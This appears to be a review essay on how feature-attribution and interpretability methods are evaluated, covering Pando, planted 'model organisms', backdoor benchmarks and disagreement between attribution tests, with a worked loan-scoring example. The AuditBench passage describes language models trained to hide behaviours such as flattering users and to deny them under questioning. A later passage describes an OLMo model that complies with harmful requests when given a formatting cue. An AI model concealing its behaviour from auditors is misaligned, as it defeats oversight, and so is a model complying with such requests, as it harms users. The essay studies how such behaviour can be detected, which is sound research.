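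Average scores from the logit lens can make an irrelevant field look more important than one the model uses. Price gets −1.7 in copies of the model that ignore it, while brand gets −9.5 in copies that use it. RelP scores the used field higher, giving 7.3 to an unused price and 10.2 to a used brand. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the gradient methods respond to how the model decides, while the other tools respond mostly to what the question is about.

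### Decisions instead of reference attributions

Pando's main score, like the prediction tests with human participants, doesn't require knowing the correct attributions, because anyone can observe how a copy answers a new question.

The test still depends on how well GPT-5.1 can interpret each tool's output, and some outputs are much easier to use. The prompt for the gradient methods explains that fields with higher scores are more likely to belong to the rule. The output of circuit tracing could run to about 200,000 tokens (word fragments), even after filtering. The variance analysis makes it unlikely that the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders failed only because GPT-5.1 misread their output, but it didn't cover circuit tracing.

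The score also rewards attributions only for helping to predict answers to typical questions. A tool that revealed how a model behaves in one rare and dangerous situation would hardly raise the score. The F1 score does require a definition of relevance. A field counts as relevant if resampling it, with the other fields held fixed, changes the answer more than 1% of the time. This resembles the marginal definition of attribution.

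Zhong and colleagues trust failures on Pando more than successes, because real audits are harder. The setting particularly favours gradient methods. Every decisive field is stated explicitly in the question, so adding up credit over each field's words gives scores for exactly the right units. In ordinary text, the decisive feature might be a writer's tone, which can't be matched to a specific set of words.

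### Implanted behaviours and backdoors

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, in which the investigator doesn't know what kind of behaviour to look for. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or criticising AI regulation. They planted the behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An investigator agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right.

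With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write many prompts for the target to continue as plain text, without the usual chat format. The benefit of tools that look inside the model depended on how the target was trained. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker method against confessing, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models trained with the stronger method.

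The comparison between tools is less controlled than in Pando, where every tool worked on the same ten questions. Sheshadri and colleagues limited the investigator's own writing to 25,000 tokens but didn't count the tools' output. Petri, an automated questioner, held conversations from 106 starting instructions, and the investigator could read the 50 that looked most suspicious. The sparse autoencoder tool used 50 generic prompts chosen in advance. If none of them touched on the hidden behaviour, the tool had little chance of revealing it. But agents with Petri did worse (30.9%) than agents with ordinary chat, so a larger budget didn't guarantee success.

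AuditBench also doesn't control how easily a model's behaviour can be spotted in conversation. Some of its models flatter users in almost every reply, so the investigator can identify the behaviour without a tool. The investigator only has to name the behaviour, so a correct guess doesn't show that a tool attributed the behaviour to the right part of the input or the model.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) score attributions directly in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. Their benchmark, BackX, retrains an image classifier on pictures that carry a trigger pattern and a false label, until the trigger determines its output. An attribution method should then credit the trigger. To test this, the experimenters take a picture with the trigger and replace the most-credited pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean picture.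 If the attribution is right, this removes the trigger.

The replacement pixels come from a real picture, so the result looks more natural than one with grey patches. But an image with half a trigger may still be unlike anything in training. Using the clean picture as the replacement also sets a baseline, which may put methods that compare with a black image at a disadvantage.

Yang and colleagues rate benchmarks on four criteria: the test should leave the model unchanged, avoid unfamiliar inputs, supply reference values that can be checked, and use a score that responds to errors. They give BackX 3.5 out of 4 and no other benchmark more than 3. ROAR loses marks because it retrains the model. BackX also retrains the model, but it applies the attribution method to the retrained model, so the attribution and the test describe the same network. However, it still tests attributions for a network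 with a backdoor rather than for the original classifier.

### Are planted rules easier to find?

One reason to expect tools to do better on planted models than on ordinary ones is that a planted rule may be stored more simply. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a finding by Minder and co-authors that fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A behaviour that developed gradually from varied data may be more spread out.

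The second is that the rule may not fully describe the model. A copy in Pando can depart from its tree on up to 5% of questions, so something other than the tree must affect those answers. Scoring predictions against the copy's actual answers accounts for this, but the variance analysis assumes that the tree describes the copy completely. In an ordinary model, most of what needs explaining may be unplanned influences like these.

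Third, developers may tune their tools to planted cases. Zhong and colleagues had a coding agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve on the existing methods, using the car-buying copies without explanations. The best version beat RelP by 2.0 points on those copies, by 1.4 points in the other two scenarios and by 0.8 points on copies with false explanations. These margins are small compared with the uncertainty, but they shrink as one would expect if some of the improvement were specific to the practice cases.

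All three reasons support trusting failures more than successes, but planting a rule can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the car-buying copies without explanations and found that training had damaged them. The copies scored 86% as well as the original Gemma in general conversation and 47% as well on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Wang and colleagues then undid much of the damage by planting the same trees again with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

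Wang and colleagues also ran nine tools on both sets of copies. The more a copy's general knowledge and conversation improved, the more the logit lens helped agents recover its rule. Changes in these and the other quality scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the logit lens's improvement. They stress that this is only a correlation. But if damage to the copies kept the logit lens from revealing the rule, its failure in Pando is weaker evidence about ordinary models, which don't have this damage.

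One of Pando's robustness checks is consistent with this. When Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training data, agents with the logit lens scored 82.8% on trees of depth 1 to 3, compared with 78.4% for the baseline. Without the web text, the scores were 80.0% and 80.3%. The gain may be due to chance, since each figure comes from only 60 models and mixing in instruction-following data produced no gain.

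### Making planted models more realistic

Supporters of planted models can reply that researchers can make them more realistic one step at a time. The small networks of InterpBench were an early step, and each known flaw suggests the next. Wang and colleagues propose moving a trained model part of the way back towards the original by averaging their weights:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}.$$

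They tried this on a model trained to recommend more aggressive treatment for young patients. At $q = 0.8$, the model still gave the biased answer about as often as before, and its other abilities were closer to those of the original model. Below about $q = 0.6$, the bias became too weak.

How closely a model resembles the original doesn't affect results for all planted behaviours in the same way. A tool similar to the logit lens revealed more about a planted racial bias in models with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less about a planted gender bias in models that conversed better (−0.40). Researchers therefore can't assume that damage to a model always makes a tool look worse, or correct every result by the same amount.

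Making a model more realistic can also make researchers less certain of its mechanism. If they force a model to compute its answer in a particular way, they know the mechanism, but the training is unnatural. If they let the model learn from realistic data, they know which behaviour they wanted but not how the model produces it. They can still use the second kind of model in tests that score predictions or detected behaviours, but less easily in tests that need reference attributions.

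Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, come closest to measuring whether results carry over. They planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in two language models with about a billion parameters each. They planted each habit using seven training methods, adjusted so that all versions showed the habit about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the habit into the original training data for one stage of OLMo 2, a language model whose data are public. They also trained "student" models on the outputs of the models with planted habits.

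They then tried to detect the habits with four tools. One was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. It led to the right habit 41.1% of the time in the planted models and 16.3% in the students. The version with the habit worked into the original data was among the hardest to detect the habit in for nearly every comparison that used activation oracles or steering, which alters a model's activity while it writes. How the other training methods ranked in difficulty depended on the habit, the tool and the underlying model.

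A tool's success on one model with a planted habit is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another model with the same habit, let alone on an ordinary model. The results also support the suspicion that common training methods make planted habits too easy to find. But Szablewski and colleagues didn't test gradient-based attributions, so their results don't show whether RelP's advantage in Pando would survive more realistic training. Even their most realistic models still contain planted habits.

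### Two experiments on transfer

None of these studies compares the same tools on a planted behaviour and on one that a model learned in ordinary training. The simplest way would be to run Pando's test without planting anything. Researchers could ask the original Gemma whether to buy a car, and agents could try to predict its answers from ten examples and a tool's output. The score doesn't use the planted tree, so it would still work. Researchers would lose the F1 scores based on the planted fields, the variance analysis and the control over explanations, and they would need questions on which Gemma's answers vary enough. But they could see whether RelP still beat the baseline and whether the logit lens still failed.

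A second experiment could start from a behaviour that arose by accident. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes one in OLMo 2 7B. After a standard round of preference training, the model became much more likely to comply with harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. Before that round, it almost never complied. Anyone can verify that compliance depends on the instruction by adding or deleting it.

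Researchers could plant the same behaviour in the earlier version of OLMo 2 by several methods and match how often it appears. Agents with equal budgets would then predict which new requests the planted and natural models comply with. If the tools ranked in the same order on both kinds of model, that would be direct evidence that results carry over for this behaviour. A general conclusion would need many such cases, because Szablewski and colleagues' results varied between habits.

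## Whether different tests agree on the best method, and how to find out why they do not

If removal tests, planted truths and experiments with people all ranked the same attribution method first, anyone could use that method without deciding what attribution means. The dispute about definitions would remain, but it would matter much less in practice.

Agreement between tests is weaker evidence if the tests share a flaw. For example, blurring an attribution improves its score under both ROAR and ROAD, so a method could win both tests just by producing smooth attributions. In the studies below, though, the tests often disagree.

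### Explanations of the same prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all of them ignored differences in the attribution values, because they knew LIME and SHAP produce different quantities. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One mentioned a refused loan where one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against the refusal.

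Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on two tabular datasets, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. One of the tabular datasets, COMPAS, has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. When the methods were used to explain a neural network's predictions about these defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.

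The amount of disagreement depends on how it is measured. *Feature agreement* is the fraction of top features that two explanations share, and *rank agreement* also requires the shared features to have the same rank. For the top five of the seven features in COMPAS, two random rankings would have an average feature agreement of 71% but a rank agreement of only 14%. High feature agreement on COMPAS is therefore weak evidence that two methods agree. For the news articles, which have about 44 words each, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 10%.

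On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures slopes, and the second measures contributions relative to a baseline. In a linear model with a baseline of zero, the methods within each pair would give identical results, but the two pairs could still rank the features differently. Krishna and colleagues also ran the sampling methods until the results settled, or with far more samples than usual, so much of the disagreement probably comes from how the methods define attribution.

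The size of the features matters too. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) assigned credit to large segments of the image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad assigned credit to single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. These pairs also differ in other ways, so a fairer comparison would first add up the pixel credits within the same segments.

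Practitioners had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of the responses described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said the respondent didn't know what to do. When explanations disagreed, people chose KernelSHAP about two-thirds of the time when it was an option.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests making agreement between explanations part of the model's training objective. The choice of explanation method could then matter less to users. But because the model would have been trained to produce this agreement, it couldn't serve as independent evidence that the explanations were right.

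### Whether tests rank the methods alike

Disagreements between explanations would be easier to resolve if the tests agreed on which explanation was better. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked whether several removal tests agreed, using one network, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and an edge filter.

The deletion test removed the pixels with the most credit first. A second test removed the pixels with the least credit first, so better methods made the network's confidence fall more slowly. Gradient times input or SHAP won the deletion test, depending on whether the removed pixels were replaced with an average colour or random colours. In the second test, the edge filter was one of the two best methods and gradient times input came last.

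Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. One is that the edge filter gives little credit to plain areas such as sky, and painting over these with an average colour removes little information. The other is that gradient times input and SHAP give negative credit to pixels that supposedly count against the network's answer, and the second test removes these pixels first. Removing them should raise the network's confidence, but on 59% of the images it was already above 0.99 and had almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 0.8, both methods did better than a random order.

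They also measured whether each test ranked the methods consistently from image to image, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings for different images, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value for any test in the experiment was 0.48. Removing the edge filter, which that test consistently ranked low, reduced the value to 0.37.

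A test with a low alpha can still help in choosing a method. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) treats an identical ranking on every image as the ideal, but different methods may be better for different images. An average over 10,000 images can also be precise even when results vary a lot from image to image. A low alpha is a bigger problem for a doctor who has one scan and wants to know which of two heat maps to trust.

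*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to 14 tests, more than a dozen methods and eight image datasets, with 256 images from each. Most pairs of tests had low correlations. On ImageNet, versions of the same test that differed only in how they replaced removed pixels had correlations between 0.54 and 0.92. The type of test therefore seems to matter more than how pixels are replaced, although both matter.

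These correlations are easy to misread. Both groups calculated them across images, separately for each attribution method. They show whether two tests agree about which *images* a method explains well, which is a different question from which *method* is best. Here are some illustrative scores, where higher is better:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1, method A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Test 1, method B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
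| Test 2, method A | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Test 2, method B | 0.4 | 0.5 |

For each method, the two tests rank the images in opposite orders, so the correlation is −1. Yet method A scores better on both images under both tests.

Comparing the methods' results directly gives better evidence. On all but the three simplest datasets, Gevaert and colleagues found that methods with coarse maps, such as GradCAM and LIME, did well on some tests, while methods with fine-grained maps, such as DeepSHAP, did well on others. A test that gives high scores for finding a whole region will favour different methods from one that gives high scores for finding a few decisive pixels.

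The dataset also affected the results. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT and takes more compute. By most tests, it beat DeepLIFT on 60–80% of ImageNet images, but on MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every test. XRAI, which gives credit to regions, passed the weight-randomisation check on MNIST and failed it on other datasets. Gevaert and colleagues therefore advise people to run the tests on their own data and model.

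Researchers keep adding tests. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) collected automatic tests of explanations from 362 publications, sorted them into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use. Researchers also study how to check the tests themselves, and *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for this called MetaQuantus.

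### Three causes of disagreement

Two methods or two tests can disagree for three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Cause | What points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The gap changes from run to run and shrinks with more computation | Compute more, or compute exactly |
| Different definitions | The gap remains when both calculations are exact, and disappears when both use the same definition | Decide which question to answer |
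| A test that doesn't measure what it claims | An explanation made without the model scores well, or the correct values score badly | Repair or drop the test |

The edge filter's success in Tomsett and colleagues' second test is an example of the third cause. The filter's output doesn't depend on the network, so its score isn't evidence that it describes the network well.

Tests can have estimation error too. One of Gevaert and colleagues' tests, *Sensitivity-n*, removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the sum of their credits predicts the change in output. It uses 100 sets per image, a tiny fraction of the possible sets. When they repeated the test 100 times on the same images, the scores for large photographs were noisy. Removing whole segments instead of pixels made the scores more stable, because there are far fewer sets of segments. But it also changed what the test measures,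 since a method can be right about segments and wrong about the pixels inside them.

The first sign in the table can mislead because some shortcuts give the same wrong result on every run. DeepSHAP did this when it confused positive and negative contributions in a hand-built network. Repeating the calculation wouldn't reveal the error, so it helps to compare the shortcut with an exact calculation on a small model.

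### Diagnosing a disagreement about a refused loan

A lending model with ten features is small enough for an exact calculation. Everything in this example, including the numbers, is illustrative.

The model adds up risk points for ten warning signs. An applicant gets 20 points for a missed payment, a court judgment or both, 9 for a short credit history, 6 for high debt and 4 for low income. Each of five minor signs, such as a recent change of address, adds 1 point. The lender has refused an applicant who scored 39, with all of the first five signs and none of the minor ones.

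Two analysts use programs that both report "Shapley values" to explain the refusal. The first analyst's two main reasons are the court judgment and the short credit history, while the second's main reason is high debt.

To check the first program for estimation error, the analyst can calculate the Shapley values exactly. The program treats a removed sign as cleared, and ten features have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets, so the analyst can run the model on all of them. The missed payment and the court judgment get 10 each, and the short history gets 9. The program therefore left out the missed payment because of estimation error.

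It had sampled only 16 random orders. In each order, whichever of the missed payment and the judgment comes first gets all 20 points and the other gets none. With $m$ orders, the standard error of each credit is $10/\sqrt{m}$, or 2.5 points here. Unless each comes first exactly eight times, one of them gets 8.75 points or less and falls below the short history. This happens in 80% of repetitions. Sampling 400 orders reduces that to about 4%, but requires about 4,000 runs of the model, roughly four times as many as the exact calculation.

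**Changing the replacement rule.** The exact values still put high debt fourth, so the first program's sampling error can't explain the second analyst's answer. The second program replaces a removed sign with the answer of a randomly chosen past applicant. Suppose the signs are statistically independent among past applicants, so that marginal and conditional replacement give the same result. The exact credits are then:

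| Warning sign | Past applicants who have it | Credit if removal clears the sign | Credit if removal uses a past applicant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed payment | 40% | 10 | 4.5 |
| court judgment | 25% | 10 | 4.5 |
| short credit history | 60% | 9 | 3.6 |
| high debt | 10% | 6 | 5.4 |
| low income | 50% | 4 | 2.0 |
| each minor sign | 20% | 0 | −0.2 |

High debt moves from fourth to first because it is rare. It adds 6 points, and 90% of past applicants don't have it, so it gets $6 \times 0.9 = 5.4$. A short history adds 9 points, but only 40% of past applicants don't have one, so it gets $9 \times 0.4 = 3.6$. Both columns are exact, but the first compares the applicant with somebody who has no warning signs, and the second with a typical past applicant.

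Each analyst may still claim that the credit they assign to a missed payment shows how much it matters to the score. They can test this claim once they specify a change to the input. For example, they could clear the missed payment and leave everything else alone, or replace the payment record with those of random past applicants and average the resulting scores.

The analysts use their credits to predict the fall in score for new applicants who have missed a payment. For comparison, they also make a constant guess, the most common fall among earlier applicants with a missed payment. This is 20 points for the first change and 12 for the second. In a large sample, the average absolute errors would be:

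| Prediction | Clearing the missed payment | Using past applicants' records |
|---|---|---|
| credits from the first rule | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| credits from the second rule | 8.25 | 2.25 |
| constant guess | 5 | 3 |

A quarter of these applicants also have a court judgment, so clearing the missed payment doesn't lower their score. The first rule gives the missed payment 10 points for them and the correct 20 for the others, so its average error is $0.25 \times 10 = 2.5$. Each rule beats the constant guess on the matching change and does worse than it on the other. The lender can therefore use each set of credits to predict the effects of only one kind of change.

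The analysts should also check that the test detects credits assigned to the wrong applicant. If they gave each applicant the credits of another randomly chosen applicant with a missed payment, the first rule's average error on the first change would rise from 2.5 to 6.25, so the test does detect the swap. If the error had stayed at 2.5, a good score would not have been evidence that individual explanations were accurate.

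### What to state with an attribution

The two analysts could have avoided much of the confusion by stating their replacement rules. Sarpong and Commey identify five choices that distinguish attribution methods. Not every choice applies to every method:

- *Absent features.* What does the model receive in place of a feature that is absent? This was the choice that moved high debt from fourth to first.
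- *Baseline.* Which input or set of inputs does the method compare with? For the second analyst, the answer must include which past applicants the program drew from.
- *Path.* Methods such as integrated gradients need a route from the baseline to the input.
- *Perturbation distribution.* Methods such as LIME change the input at random, and the result depends on how large the changes are and which ones are common.
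- *Conservation rule.* Some methods pass credit backwards through a network, so that each layer hands on the total it received. The rule determines how each unit divides its share.

Their ten-item checklist also covers the model and the exact output, what counts as a feature, the axioms that hold, and the number of samples and random seeds. It includes a check such as weight randomisation, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known problems that apply. The output matters because features can get different credit for the same prediction depending on whether it is expressed as a probability or as log odds. Researchers should also say whether they took absolute values or smoothed the map before displaying it.

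Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a credit-risk model that has 14 features and 1,000 reference records. Their sample entry for faithfulness is an infidelity of 0.012 under random noise. Readers can't tell whether this is good without knowing how a trivial prediction would score, so I would add a simple baseline, such as the constant guess above. None of the ten items covers the purpose of the attribution, which the lender needs to settle first because it determines which replacement rule is appropriate.

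To explain a disagreement between two methods, they recommend checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing the replacement rules and baselines, and then measuring the approximation errors. If everything matches, they would call the remaining disagreement substantive, though it may still come from a difference in definition, as when integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley disagreed about $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the same baseline.

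A disagreement between two methods can reveal something about the model when both calculations are exact and both definitions are known. In the lending model, clearing the missed payment alone changes the score by 0, while its Shapley value under the same replacement rule is 10. The two numbers would be equal in a model that only added up points for each sign, so the gap shows that the missed payment interacts with another sign. Sarpong and Commey therefore go too far when they argue that a disagreement between methods based on different choices reflects those choices and not the model.

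### Does averaging the tests help?

Single tests are unreliable, but averaging many of them helps when they measure the same thing and make independent errors. For example, repeating Sensitivity-n with new random sets of pixels and averaging the scores would reduce the noise without changing what the test measures.

When tests measure different things, anyone who chooses the weights for averaging them is also choosing between the definitions behind them, perhaps without noticing. If we give equal weights to the two columns of prediction errors from the lending example, the first rule scores 5.5, the second 5.25 and the constant guess 4. The constant guess has the lowest average error, even though it came second in both tests and ignores everything about the applicant except the missed payment. The first rule wins if the test of clearing the payment gets more than 69% of the weight, and the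 second rule wins if that test gets less than 19%.

Weighting every test equally is also a choice, because it favors whichever kind of test is most common. Of Gevaert and colleagues' 14 tests, six depend mainly on the features with the most credit, three on those with the least, and five on the whole attribution. They didn't average the tests, but an equal average would give the first group 43% of the weight just because researchers have invented more tests of that kind. Adding the versions with blurred and random replacements would give the removal tests even more weight.

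Gevaert and colleagues suggest choosing tests by hand or in a pilot study, based partly on how consistently each test ranks the methods. Consistency is a risky criterion because Max-sensitivity, one of the two most consistent tests, measures whether an attribution is stable, not whether it is accurate.

Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several tests and investigating why their results differ. Reporting the scores separately makes this possible. In the lending example, a reader who sees both columns can choose the column that matches the change they have in mind. If the report gave only the average, they would conclude that neither set of credits was worth using.
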